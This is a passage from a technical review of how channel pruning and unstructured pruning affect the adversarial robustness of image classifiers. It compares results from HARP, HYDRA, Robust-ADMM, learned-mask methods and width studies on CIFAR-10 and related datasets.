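A more specific explanation comes from Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*. Write a layer as a matrix $W$ with one row for each filter. If an attacker can shift every input by up to $\epsilon$, a row's output can shift by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the row's absolute weights. The largest of these row sums, $\|W\|_\infty$, therefore limits how far the attack can move any output. For a matrix with $h$ rows and $h$ columns, they prove that

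$$\|W\|_\infty \le \frac{1-\tau_\nu}{1-\beta_\nu} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{h k_r} + h\tau_r}{k_\nu} \cdot \|W\|_F.$$

Here $k_\nu$ is the number of rows that dominate the matrix, $\tau_\nu$ is the share of the row sums that lies outside them, and $\beta_\nu$ measures how unequal the dominant rows are. $k_r$ and $\tau_r$ are the corresponding quantities for individual weights within each row, and $\|W\|_F$ is the overall size of the weights. The bound rises when fewer rows dominate and falls when fewer weights dominate within each row.

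Channel and weight sparsity therefore push the bound in opposite directions. Suppose a layer keeps 10% of its weights, all of equal size, and $\|W\|_F$ stays fixed. If the remaining weights fill a tenth of the rows, the largest row sum is about 3.2 times that of the dense layer. If they are spread evenly over all the rows, it is about 0.32 times that of the dense layer. Training doesn't keep $\|W\|_F$ fixed, and attacks rarely reach the bound, so the true difference is probably much smaller than tenfold.

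Barsbey and colleagues experimented mostly on unpruned networks. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that concentrates the weights in a few filters, then attacked it with a version of APGD. As the penalty grew, robust accuracy fell faster than clean accuracy. The pattern was nearly the same with adversarial training at 8/255. When they pruned filters, the network trained with the penalty held up better at high pruning rates than the one trained without it, but never reached the accuracy the other network had before pruning. So concentrating weights in a few filters, which makes a network easier to prune by filter, seems to make it less robust even before pruning.

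The 2019 experiments by Sehwag and colleagues point the other way. They describe robust accuracy as almost as stable as clean accuracy when no retraining follows pruning. Robust accuracy did reach a 5% loss slightly sooner, at about five sixths of the pruning rate that clean accuracy could stand, but that fraction was the same for unstructured and channel pruning. After pruning to a 90% rate with adversarial retraining, their networks kept these shares of their unpruned accuracy:

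| Network and pattern | Robust accuracy kept (PGD) | Clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, unstructured | 92% | 96% |
| VGG16, channel | 96% | 85% |
| Wide-ResNet-28-5, unstructured | 93% | 99% |
| Wide-ResNet-28-5, channel | 81% | 76% |

Both networks lost more clean accuracy than robust accuracy when channel pruning replaced unstructured pruning. In the 2024 benchmark by Piras and colleagues, the two losses were closer to equal. At a 90% pruning rate on VGG16, HARP's channel-pruned network had 82% of the clean accuracy of its unstructured one and 83% of the robust accuracy under AutoAttack. For Robust-ADMM, the figures were 78% and 80%.

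*Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) calls the findings in this area contradictory and cites one study in which structured pruning made naturally trained networks about as robust as adversarial training would. That claim is questionable because Ye and colleagues measured 0% robust accuracy under PGD for every naturally trained ResNet they tested, and Sehwag and colleagues warn that some earlier pruning-based defences lost their robustness once the attacker adapted to them.

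Some of the disagreement arises because the studies compare different accuracies. The VGG4 experiment compares the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network with the clean accuracy of a separate, naturally trained one. The 2019 table and the benchmark compare the robust and clean accuracy of the same adversarially trained network, where a shortage of weights can lower both. The mix of training images may also matter. Sehwag and colleagues trained only on adversarial examples in 2019, while Barsbey and colleagues made only half of each batch adversarial. Clean images in the batch protect clean accuracy, so a network with too few weights may lose robustness first.

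## Why robustness suffers when layers become narrower

Channel pruning and unstructured pruning leave different kinds of network. Take a layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3-by-3 kernels, and keep one weight in 256. Channel pruning leaves four input and four output channels, connected by all 4 × 4 × 9 = 144 possible weights. Unstructured pruning also leaves 144 weights, but it can spread them over all 64 filters. At each position in the image, the narrow layer then outputs four numbers, each computed from 36 weights, while the sparse layer outputs 64 numbers, each computed from two or three. Several papers argue that robust classification needs large networks, but most of them change the number of channels and the number of weights together, so they don't separate the two effects.

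### Why a robust boundary may need more capacity

Mądry and colleagues argued in 2017 that a robust network needs much more capacity than an ordinary one. Capacity is, loosely, how complicated a function the network can represent, and papers usually measure it by width or the number of weights. They reasoned that a robust classifier has to keep a whole box around each training image, extending $\epsilon$ in every direction, on the correct side of its decision boundary.

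Suppose images have only two pixels. Class A contains the points (0, 1) and (4, 1), and class B contains (2, 0). A horizontal line at height 0.5 separates the classes, even if an attacker can move each coordinate by 0.4. If the attacker can move each coordinate by 0.6, no straight line works, because the class B point can rise to 0.6 while the class A points on either side can drop to 0.4. A boundary with one bend still works, such as a roof that peaks at (2, 1) and falls by half a unit for every unit to the left or right. Most of these networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and each unit can add a bend to the boundary. Narrowing a layer removes units, so it limits how many bends the boundary can have.

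The original evidence came from Mądry and colleagues, who widened the layers of a CIFAR-10 ResNet by a factor of ten and found that both clean and robust accuracy rose. They also found that larger networks better resisted transfer attacks, where the attacker computes the perturbation on a different network.

Ye and colleagues later tested much smaller networks. Their narrowest network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, reached 98.3% clean accuracy with ordinary training. Adversarial training of the same network failed, with clean and robust accuracy both at 11.35%. The network had to be four times as wide before adversarial training worked. At that width, it reached 98.2% clean accuracy and 91.4% accuracy under PGD.

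The accuracy of their CIFAR-10 ResNets declined more gradually between size 16, the full network, and size 1. With ordinary training, size 1 had 11% lower clean accuracy than size 16 (84.2% against 94.8%). With adversarial training, its robust accuracy was 30% lower (34.4% against 49.3%) and its clean accuracy was 31% lower (57.2% against 82.7%). Narrowing therefore reduced accuracy proportionally almost three times as much with adversarial training as with ordinary training, although size 1 also has only about 1/256 of the weights.

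### Whether wider networks are really more robust

Extra width doesn't automatically help. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, start from the observation that an image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly and the attack can't change the prediction. They call the share of images whose prediction the attack can't change the perturbation stability. Adversarial training trades this off against clean accuracy through a constant $\lambda$:

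$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - L(\theta, x, y)\Big].$$

The bracketed term is the extra loss that the attack causes. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula reduces to the adversarial training objective of Mądry and colleagues, and a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on stability.

Wu and colleagues mainly used TRADES, a variant in which the bracket measures how much the attack changes the network's predictions. They trained 34-layer residual networks with 1, 5 or 10 times the basic width on CIFAR-10, first with the usual $\lambda = 6$ and then with five larger values. The table shows accuracy and stability in percent under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

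| Width | $\lambda$ | Robust | Clean | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 47.8 | 76.3 | 69.3 |
| 5 | 6 | 54.5 | 84.4 | 68.3 |
| 10 | 6 | 54.2 | 84.9 | 67.3 |
| 1 | 9 (best) | 48.0 | 73.8 | 71.9 |
| 5 | 12 (best) | 55.6 | 81.6 | 72.0 |
| 10 | 18 (best) | 56.4 | 82.2 | 72.0 |

At $\lambda = 6$, the widest network is the least stable and no more robust than the one half as wide, but when $\lambda$ is chosen separately for each width, the widest network is the most robust. Greater width also helped against a stronger attack, AutoAttack, where doubling the width of a 28-layer network from 10 to 20 raised accuracy from 60.0% to 61.8% with extra unlabelled training data.

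The three networks are all about 72% stable at their best settings. The wide networks' advantage in robust accuracy therefore comes from higher clean accuracy, and a narrow network must misclassify more images to be equally stable. This fits the pruning results on CIFAR-10, where channel pruning usually lowered clean accuracy at least as much as robust accuracy.

Most of the robust accuracy gained by widening a network comes at small widths. Going from width 1 to width 5 multiplies the number of weights by about 25 and adds 7.6 points of robust accuracy, while going from 5 to 10 multiplies them by four and adds 0.8. Narrow networks also lose proportionally more robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, which is harder than CIFAR-10. The narrow network's best robust accuracy was 74% of the widest network's on CIFAR-100 (24.3% against 33.0%), compared with 85% on CIFAR-10.

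Wu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why wide networks are less stable. For a fully connected network with width $m$ and depth $H$, they prove that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is at most of order $\sqrt{mH}$. A larger gradient lets a small perturbation change the loss more. The proof covers perturbations of limited Euclidean length and assumes that training moves the weights only slightly from their starting values. It gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that wide networks have larger gradients, but measurements during training did.

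If a channel-pruned network behaves like a narrow dense one, a $\lambda$ tuned for the full network will be too high for it. At $\lambda = 18$, the width-1 network had 47.0% robust accuracy and 70.1% clean accuracy, so the wrong setting lowered robust accuracy by one point and clean accuracy by nearly four. These losses are too small to explain the larger gaps between pruning patterns, but they could account for some of the smaller ones.

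### Widening a network without adding weights

Wu and colleagues' wider networks also have more weights, so their experiments can't separate the effects of width and weight count. An experiment can separate them by widening a dense network by a factor $k$ and removing all but about $1/k^2$ of the weights, which makes the network wider and sparser but keeps the number of weights the same. The original dense network then corresponds to a channel-pruned network, and the widened one to a network with unstructured pruning.

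*Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* (Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari, 2020) is a study of how width affects ordinary accuracy when the number of weights is fixed. Up to a certain width, widening these sparse networks improved accuracy about as much as widening dense networks, which gained weights as they widened. The effect was strongest on difficult tasks and in small networks that couldn't fit all their training data. Adversarially trained networks often can't fit their training data either, so they might benefit more than most. Width also helped in networks without ReLU units, where extra channels don't make the decision boundary more flexible, so some of the benefit probably comes from easier training.

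*Understanding the effect of sparsity on neural networks robustness* (Timpl, Entezari et al., 2021) applied the same design to robustness. The starting networks were a one-layer fully connected network, and a VGG11 and a ResNet18 with 16 channels in the first layer instead of the usual 64. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Widening such a ResNet18 to 64 channels means keeping about 6% of the wider network's weights. The paper removed weights at random before training, in proportion to the size of each layer, and kept the mask fixed during training. It then tested the trained networks against PGD, APGD, BIM (an iterative attack similar to PGD) and a one-step attack.

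Under every attack, accuracy rose as the networks became wider and sparser, then fell along with clean accuracy at extreme sparsity. Timpl and colleagues attribute the fall to too few connections between layers. VGG networks had trouble training when only about 10% of the weights remained, but ResNets could be made sparser, which the researchers credit to the ResNets' shortcut connections. They conclude that compressed networks lose robustness because they have fewer weights, not because they are sparse.

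The design separates width from weight count, but the result may not carry over to adversarial training. The main text describes ordinary gradient descent and doesn't mention adversarial training or give a perturbation limit for the attacks, so the networks were probably trained on clean images. Such networks usually have almost no robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255. The random mask is also a much weaker choice than the learned masks used in pruning. A learned mask might keep the network connected at higher sparsity, so accuracy might not start to fall until the network is sparser.

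Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, used adversarial training but pruned networks of fixed size, so sparsity rose as the number of remaining weights fell. They argue that sparsity itself improves robustness. Their theorem uses the product of the norms of a network's weight matrices to bound how quickly its class scores can change, so smaller weights give a more stable network. They extend this to the number of non-zero weights by setting the norm's exponent $p$ to zero, but the theorem requires $1/p + 1/q = 1$ with $q$ equal to 1 or 2, which rules out $p = 0$. The theorem therefore supports making weights smaller but does not directly show that having fewer non-zero weights helps.

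Their experiments do contain a rough comparison at equal weight counts. In ResNet18 they pruned filters without touching the shortcuts. If this narrowed only the inside of each block, removing 90% of the filters left about a tenth of the weights, the same as removing 90% of the individual weights in each layer. After adversarial retraining, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was as follows, with robust accuracy under 100-step PGD at 8/255:

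| ResNet18 | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 82.8 | 49.4 |
| 60% of weights removed, full width | 82.2 | 48.4 |
| 60% of filters removed | 82.6 | 48.1 |
| 90% of weights removed, full width | 80.1 | 46.8 |
| 90% of filters removed | 78.9 | 46.2 |

The narrow and sparse networks differ by about half a point of robust accuracy or less. That is within the noise, since the network with only 30% of its filters removed scored 46.6%, less than the network with 60% removed. Narrowing the layers may therefore reduce robustness only slightly as long as the shortcuts keep their full width, but this evidence is weak. Li and colleagues' magnitude baseline on CIFAR-10 lost 11 points when it removed channels instead of a similar number of weights, and it pruned the network earlier in training.

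### Pruning a large network or training a small one

If narrow layers limit robustness, it shouldn't matter much whether a narrow network comes from pruning or from training a small network directly. Ye and colleagues tested this with their ResNets on CIFAR-10, producing each size both by training from scratch and by pruning filters from larger networks during adversarial training. Each table cell lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255. A dash means the starting network would be no larger than the target.

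| Final size | Trained from scratch | Pruned from twice the width | Pruned from size 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.2 / 34.4 | 64.5 / 37.9 | 64.2 / 38.0 |
| 2 | 71.2 / 42.5 | 73.2 / 43.1 | 71.8 / 42.9 |
| 4 | 77.4 / 45.0 | 78.1 / 45.5 | 78.9 / 47.2 |
| 8 | 77.3 / 47.3 | 81.8 / 48.0 | 81.8 / 48.0 |
| 16 | 82.7 / 49.3 | – | – |

Pruning beats training from scratch at every size, but the advantage is large only at size 1, where it adds 3.5 points of robust accuracy and 7.4 of clean accuracy. At the larger sizes, pruning from twice the width adds less than a point of robust accuracy. Ye and colleagues gave the networks trained from scratch a fair chance by training them for 300 epochs and doubling the time if the loss was still falling. They picked each network's best checkpoint using the test images, which probably raised all the figures slightly.

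Ye and colleagues attribute the advantage of pruning to the way small networks fail early in adversarial training. The failed MNIST networks all scored exactly 11.35%, the share of test images that show the digit 1, so they had presumably learned to answer "1" for every image. An attacker can't change that answer, but the network is nearly useless. Ye and colleagues identify this as a saddle point, where the gradient almost vanishes even though the loss could still fall in some direction. A small network's first attempts to tell the digits apart are probably easy to attack, so they barely lower the adversarial loss, and training stalls.

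Changing the initial weights and the optimiser rarely prevented the stall. The smallest MNIST network was trained with combinations of seven initialisation methods and several optimisers, ten times each. Only two combinations ever escaped the stall, one of them in just one run out of ten, and their accuracy was still far below that of the pruned networks. A larger network gets past the stall, and pruning can then shrink it while it keeps working.

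Pruning works only if the starting network trained successfully. Pruning an MNIST network from size 2 to size 1 gave 11.35% accuracy again, because the size-2 network had also failed to train. Pruning from size 4 to size 1 gave 96.2% clean and 89.4% robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 version of LeNet, a small early convolutional network, also failed to train at size 1, with 10% accuracy. Pruning it from size 2 to size 1 gave 50.3% clean and 31.3% robust accuracy.

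The size-1 ResNet didn't stall like this and reached 57.2% when trained from scratch. A milder form of the same problem may have slowed it, but Ye and colleagues show the stalled loss only for MNIST. They also don't explain why, when pruning to size 1, starting from size 16 helped no more than starting from size 2. A likely reason is that the starting network only has to be big enough to train properly, and beyond that the final network's size limits robustness. Pruning recovers only about a quarter of the 14.9-point gap in robust accuracy between sizes 1 and 16, and the other 11 points remain whatever the starting size. The final size isn't the only limit, though, because a larger start did help when pruning to size 4, where starting from size 16 gave 47.2% robust accuracy and starting from size 8 gave 45.5%.

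Unstructured pruning may benefit more from a large starting network than channel pruning does. Sehwag and colleagues' 99% sparse VGG16 had 17 points more robust accuracy when pruned from a large network than when trained sparse from scratch. Their networks and training data differ from those of Ye and colleagues, so the gains aren't directly comparable. But a sparse network that keeps all its channels can probably preserve more of what the large network computed than a network with four channels in its first layer.

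Wang and colleagues reached a different conclusion about filter pruning. They compared filter-pruned networks with networks of the same shape that started from random weights, and found that the inherited weights helped little or not at all. Inherited weights almost always helped when they pruned individual weights instead. Network size may help explain why the filter-pruning result differs from Ye and colleagues'. On the assumption above, Wang and colleagues' smallest filter-pruned ResNet18 had about 1.1 million weights, while Ye and colleagues' size-1 network had about 44,000. In Ye and colleagues' table, too, the robustness advantage from pruning mostly disappears above size 1.

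The two groups also disagree about "winning tickets", small subnetworks that can be trained alone from the original network's initial weights. Ye and colleagues gave narrow MNIST networks the initial weights of larger ones, and most of the narrowest still stalled. Wang and colleagues removed individual weights from a ResNet18 in four rounds, to about 80% sparsity, and the remaining subnetwork reached 48.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.4% for the full network. Wang and colleagues attribute the different results to Ye and colleagues' layer-by-layer pruning, which can leave small layers with too few weights. But Wang and colleagues' tickets kept all their channels, so width may explain part of the difference.

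Another of their experiments suggests that a full-size network can benefit from its extra weights. They trained a 90% sparse VGG16 ticket to 45.2% robust accuracy, restored the pruned weights to their initial values, and continued training. The full network then reached 47.5%, compared with 44.7% for a full network trained from scratch. In some comparisons, pruning may therefore appear harmless because the full-size network was not trained as well as it could have been.

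### When removing channels does no harm

Wang and colleagues also provide the best evidence that channel pruning can be harmless in adversarially trained networks. They used network slimming, which ranks channels across the whole network by their batch normalisation scaling factors and so removes different shares from different layers. After losing 60% of its channels, a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 went from 82.8% to 83.6% clean accuracy and from 49.4% to 49.5% robust accuracy. After losing 90%, a VGG16 went from 78.6% to 79.5% clean accuracy and from 44.7% to 43.8% robust accuracy.

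On Tiny-ImageNet, removing some filters raised robust accuracy. A ResNet18 without 60% of its filters scored 15.9% under PGD, against 14.4% for the full network, although clean accuracy fell by a percentage point. With 90% of the filters removed, robust accuracy returned to 14.4% and clean accuracy fell from 41.9% to 36.8%. Removing 90% of the individual weights across the network instead, which keeps the layers wide, gave 17.3% robust and 42.2% clean accuracy. So a smaller network can be more robust than an overfitted large one, but here robustness improved more when the layers stayed wide.

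Wu and colleagues' results suggest one way this could happen. A narrower network is more stable at the same $\lambda$, so if $\lambda$ is too low for the full network, removing channels acts as extra regularisation. With a generalised form of standard adversarial training at $\lambda = 1.25$, their width-5 network had 53.1% robust accuracy and their width-10 network had 52.0%. At $\lambda = 2$, the width-5 network had 54.1% and the width-10 network had 55.8%. If so, some of the gains from channel pruning would disappear if the unpruned network were trained with a better $\lambda$. Rerunning Wang and colleagues' comparison at several values of $\lambda$ would test this.

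The loss of robustness may also depend on which layers lose channels. *GRAPE* (2026), which describes a method for growing a small network during adversarial training, cites a study by Huang and colleagues of depth and width in adversarially trained networks. They found that more parameters don't necessarily make a network more robust, and that reducing the capacity of the last stage can sometimes help. That stage holds most of the weights in a CIFAR-10 ResNet18, so pruning channels mainly there could remove many weights with little loss of robust accuracy. Cutting every layer equally also narrows the early layers, which already have few channels.

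Other papers report that pruning improves robustness without adversarial training. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) argues this for individual weights, and *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness* (Jordao and Pedrini, 2021) argues it for filters and whole layers. Jordao and Pedrini trained networks on clean images, removed some of the filters, fine-tuned on clean images again, and attacked the networks with FGSM at 8/255. Removing filters from a ResNet56 on CIFAR-10 raised its accuracy under attack from 21.6% to 25.3%, and the best of five ways to choose the filters gave a gain of 4.3 points, but VGG16's accuracy under attack fell by 2.2 points.

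Jordao and Pedrini didn't use PGD or AutoAttack, and the remaining 25% would probably disappear under either, as it does for most naturally trained networks. Another of their results also suggests that the measurement is fragile. They removed filters one at a time without retraining, and about 80% of these removals raised FGSM accuracy while lowering clean accuracy by at most one point. It is more likely that almost any small change to the network disturbs a one-step attack than that four in five filters each make the network less robust.

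Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021), in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, attacked more carefully but used much smaller perturbations. They also trained only on clean images, because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. They pruned filters, kernels or individual weights from four networks, repeated each experiment five times, and attacked with 40-step PGD and two attacks that measure perturbation size differently. For ResNet18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the largest PGD limit was 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet limit.

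At that limit, removing half the individual weights raised ResNet18's accuracy from 34.8% to 37.7%. Removing three quarters left it unchanged, and removing 15 of every 16 cut it to 15.8%. The attacks on this network used 256 images, so the gain from removing half the weights is about eight images per run. Filter pruning did best against an attack that limits the Euclidean size of the perturbation, even at high compression, but heavy filter pruning reduced accuracy considerably under PGD. Filter pruning also reduced clean accuracy much faster than weight pruning did. At 16-fold compression, removing the smallest filters across the network left 66.6%, while removing the smallest weights left 86.0%.

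## Choosing which channels to remove and how many from each layer

The simplest channel-pruning methods delete the smallest filters and remove the same share from every layer, so some of the robustness loss attributed to narrow layers may come from poor choices of what to remove. Newer methods use the adversarial loss to learn which channels to remove and how many to take from each layer. On CIFAR-10 they often beat the simple methods at the same compression, but several of the gains are only in clean accuracy, and the largest gain in robust accuracy seems to come from a change in training.

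### How HARP learns scores and rates

HARP, the method of Zhao and Wressnegger, starts from an adversarially trained network and freezes its weights. As in HYDRA, every weight gets a learnable score that starts in proportion to its magnitude. Every layer also gets a learnable number $r$, which sets the fraction $a$ of its weights that the layer keeps:

$$a = a_{min} + (1 - a_{min})\,\sigma(r).$$

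The mask keeps the weights whose scores are in the top fraction $a$ of their layer, so a layer with $a = 0.1$ has a layer-wise pruning rate of 90%. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The minimum $a_{min}$ is a tenth of the fraction that the whole network should keep, so at a target of 99% sparsity, every layer keeps at least 0.1% of its weights.

HARP then searches for the scores and the values of $r$ that minimise

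$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta \odot m,\, x + \delta,\, y) \;+\; \gamma \max\Big(\frac{k}{a_t\, p} - 1,\; 0\Big),$$

where $k$ is the number of weights the mask currently keeps, $p$ is the total number, and $a_t$ is the target fraction. The second term is the compression penalty. In a run on VGG16 with a target of 99% sparsity, every layer starts by keeping 10% of its weights. That is ten times the target, so the penalty is 9 before the multiplication by $\gamma$. It falls to zero once the network reaches the target, and pruning further earns nothing.

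The multiplier $\gamma$ rises in steps, so the search favours robustness at first and compression later. In the VGG16 run, the network reached its target when $\gamma$ was 0.11. In a similar run at 99.9% sparsity, a step size of 0.01 worked well, a step size of 1.0 limited accuracy, and with a step size of 0.001 the network never reached the target.

Like HYDRA, HARP uses the straight-through estimator, which applies the mask's hard threshold on the forward pass and ignores it on the backward pass, where the true gradient would be zero. Each score's gradient is then the gradient with respect to the masked weight, multiplied by the weight itself.

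Suppose a layer has the weights 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 and currently keeps the first two. If the adversarial loss has a gradient of −0.5 at the third position and 0.2 at the fourth, multiplying each gradient by its weight gives score gradients of −0.15 and 0.02. Each product estimates how much the loss would change if that weight were restored. Gradient descent therefore raises the third score and slightly lowers the fourth, and after enough steps the third weight may replace the second.

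For the layer's rate, HARP adds these products over the whole layer and multiplies the sum by the slope of $a$ with respect to $r$. If the two kept weights contribute nothing, the sum is −0.13, so the layer will keep more of its weights. This estimate is rough because the sum includes every weight in the layer, while a higher $a$ would bring back only those with the next-highest scores. The penalty pushes every rate towards more pruning, most strongly in the largest layers, which contribute most to $k$.

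Finally, HARP fixes the mask and fine-tunes the surviving weights adversarially. At 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10, the network is already close to its final accuracy before this stage. At 99.9%, fine-tuning recovers clean accuracy but adds no robustness. The starting rates have little effect on the result. When Zhao and Wressnegger started the search from uniform, ERK and LAMP rates, the final PGD accuracies differed by at most about 0.3 points.

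### Rates against scores

To see which part does the work, Zhao and Wressnegger learned the rates and the scores separately. With rates only, each layer still ranks its weights by magnitude. With scores only, every layer loses the same share. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD, for networks that went through standard adversarial training:

| Network and sparsity | Rates only | Scores only | Both |
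|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 99% | 46.74 | 39.80 | 48.71 |
| ResNet18, 99% | 46.64 | 43.69 | 50.36 |
| VGG16, 99.9% | 28.02 | 34.03 | 37.36 |
| ResNet18, 99.9% | 27.54 | 35.92 | 39.39 |

The unpruned VGG16 scored 47.60%. At 99% sparsity, learning only the rates lowers this by less than one percentage point, while learning only the scores lowers it by nearly eight. The advantage of learned rates is clearest on VGG16, where it also appears with two other adversarial training losses. On ResNet18 trained with TRADES, learning only the scores did slightly better than learning only the rates, at 46.37% against 45.14%.

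At 99.9% sparsity the order reverses on both networks. A layer that keeps one weight in a thousand has to pick carefully, and magnitude is apparently too crude a guide. So this experiment doesn't suggest that rates matter more as pruning gets harsher. Other experiments in the same paper do. Zhao and Wressnegger took three existing methods and replaced their rates with those that LAMP recommends. The third of these, BCS-P, is a 2021 method that trains a sparse network from scratch and keeps resampling its connections. PGD accuracy changed as follows:

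| Method and network | 99% sparsity | 99.9% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Robust-ADMM, VGG16 | 37.5 → 46.4 | 17.5 → 32.4 |
| Robust-ADMM, ResNet18 | 42.3 → 48.3 | 20.6 → 34.1 |
| HYDRA, VGG16 | 41.5 → 48.0 | 21.0 → 36.0 |
| HYDRA, ResNet18 | 45.8 → 50.1 | 26.1 → 35.9 |
| BCS-P, VGG16 | 42.3 → 43.7 | 10.0 → 30.3 |
| BCS-P, ResNet18 | 45.3 → 45.4 | 12.8 → 35.2 |

Every gain is larger at 99.9%, probably because a uniform rate leaves the small layers with too few weights. VGG16's first layer has only 3 × 64 × 9 = 1,728 weights. A uniform rate of 99% leaves it 17, fewer than one for each of its 64 filters, and 99.9% leaves one or two. BCS-P, which ends up with nearly uniform rates, kept two. A filter with a single weight can only pass on a scaled copy of one colour channel. The BCS-P network did no better than guessing, which Zhao and Wressnegger blame on this layer. Protecting the layer uses few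 of the remaining weights at 99% sparsity, where a uniform rate gives each of the 512-channel layers about 23,600. As on ImageNet, HARP protects the first and last layers, while LAMP favours the middle ones.

The benefit of varying the rates at 99.9% sparsity is still unclear because it depends on the uniform-rate baseline. HYDRA and HARP's scores-only version both learn scores at a uniform rate, but on VGG16 HYDRA reached only 21.0%, against 34.0% for the scores-only version. The descriptions of the two methods don't explain this 13-point difference. LAMP's rates add 15 points over HYDRA, but HARP's learned rates add only three over the scores-only version.

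### What changes when the unit is a channel

All of these tests prune individual weights. Zhao and Wressnegger didn't repeat the comparison of rates and scores for channels, where it would be harder to interpret because narrowing one layer also shrinks the next.

The coupling also makes the best pruning rates depend on whether compression is measured in weights or operations. In the 64-channel first stage of a CIFAR-10 ResNet18, ignoring the shortcuts, deleting one channel between two layers removes 1,152 weights and about 1.18 million operations. In the 512-channel last stage, it removes 9,216 weights but only about 147,000 operations. A penalty on weights therefore narrows the late layers first, while a penalty on operations narrows the early ones first.

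For channel pruning, HARP penalises the number of operations. It starts with every channel in place and gives each input channel one score, initialised from the sum of the absolute weights applied to that channel. In a residual network, a shortcut layer uses the same pruning rate as the layer connected to it in the block, so that their channels still match. Zhao and Wressnegger set the target to the number of operations that a uniform rate would leave, so HARP is directly comparable with uniform methods.

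They tested this version on VGG16 and ResNet18 with CIFAR-10, cutting operations by factors of up to 20. They plot the accuracies under ten-step PGD but don't tabulate them. HARP and Robust-ADMM did about equally well up to a fourfold cut, but Robust-ADMM lost more accuracy at tenfold and twentyfold cuts. HYDRA's accuracy fell badly even at a twofold cut.

With uniform rates, a fourfold cut keeps half the channels in each layer, a tenfold cut about 32%, and a twentyfold cut about 22%. So learned rates and scores seem to help little until the layers become quite narrow. HYDRA's failure also suggests that learned channel scores don't help on their own. But the three methods differ in other ways too. For instance, Robust-ADMM keeps training the weights while it prunes, whereas HYDRA freezes them. HARP's channel-pruned networks still trailed its weight-pruned ones by about 4 to 7 points in the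 2024 benchmark.

One method is missing from the comparison because its published robustness depended on a flawed attack. ANP-VS, a 2020 method by Madaan and colleagues, prunes the features that adversarial perturbations distort most. Its code standardised the images, which moves many pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1, and then clipped the attacked images to that range, which weakened the attack. Zhao and Wressnegger reproduced the published setting on VGG16 and got 57.3% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD. With correctly scaled inputs, robust accuracy fell to 31.1% and clean accuracy fell from 88.3% to 76.3%.

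### Learning the channel mask during training

Vemparala and colleagues learn the channel mask during a single adversarial training run of 300 epochs, without a pre-trained network. Each input channel has a continuous mask value, which the algorithm squeezes into the range from 0 to 1 and rounds, using the same straight-through trick as HARP on the backward pass. It generates adversarial examples with a single FGSM step from a random start, so training takes much less computation than with PGD. From epoch 20 to epoch 240, the algorithm also updates the masks on a loss that penalises any operations above the target. The operation count includes the saving in the next layer, so the algorithm can trade a channel in one layer against channels in neighbouring layers.

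They compared this with AMC, which uses reinforcement learning to search for each layer's pruning rate and then ranks channels by magnitude. They adapted the search to prune individual weights as well. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, for CIFAR-10 networks pruned to a target of 30% of their original operations.

| Network and method | Individual weights | Channels |
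|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, searched rates | 79.1 / 40.4 | 67.0 / 33.9 |
| ResNet20, learned masks | 78.4 / 38.6 | 72.9 / 34.3 |
| ResNet56, searched rates | 83.9 / 41.0 | 74.8 / 37.0 |
| ResNet56, learned masks | 83.2 / 38.6 | 83.4 / 36.9 |

All of these networks share an attack, a training recipe for the unpruned network and a target number of operations, so this is one of the cleaner comparisons of channel and weight pruning. With searched rates, channel pruning is 6.5 points less robust than weight pruning on ResNet20 and 4.1 points less robust on ResNet56. With learned masks, the gaps shrink to 4.3 and 1.8 points, mainly because the weight-pruned networks are less robust than they were with searched rates. The channel-pruned networks barely changed (up by 0.4 points on ResNet20, down by 0.1 on ResNet56).

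The learned masks do recover clean accuracy, by 5.9 points on ResNet20 and 8.7 on ResNet56, where the channel-pruned network matches the weight-pruned one. At milder compression, they even reduce robustness. A ResNet56 with half its operations had 36.8% PGD accuracy with learned masks and 41.8% with searched rates, although the learned masks gave 2.7 points higher clean accuracy.

Comparisons with other papers follow the same pattern. At about 0.17 million weights, the learned masks gave 79.7% clean accuracy against 73.4% for Robust-ADMM, and both networks had 43.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD. On VGG16, the learned masks gave 82.5% clean accuracy against 52.9% for a larger network that HYDRA had channel-pruned, while accuracy under 50-step PGD was 38.4% against 38.0%. When Vemparala and colleagues pruned the VGG16 to 0.76 million weights, robust accuracy dropped to 30.2%. HYDRA's weight-pruned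 VGG16 of the same size has 48.7% under the same attack. HYDRA's extra training data accounts for some of this gap, but probably not all of it.

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive robust optimization method based on structured pruning and adversarial training*, also update the mask during adversarial training. Their algorithm adjusts how often it switches between training and pruning, balancing untried frequencies against those that have worked. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, this beat a fixed frequency by 0.8 to 3.6 points of clean accuracy and 1.3 to 8.5 points of robust accuracy.

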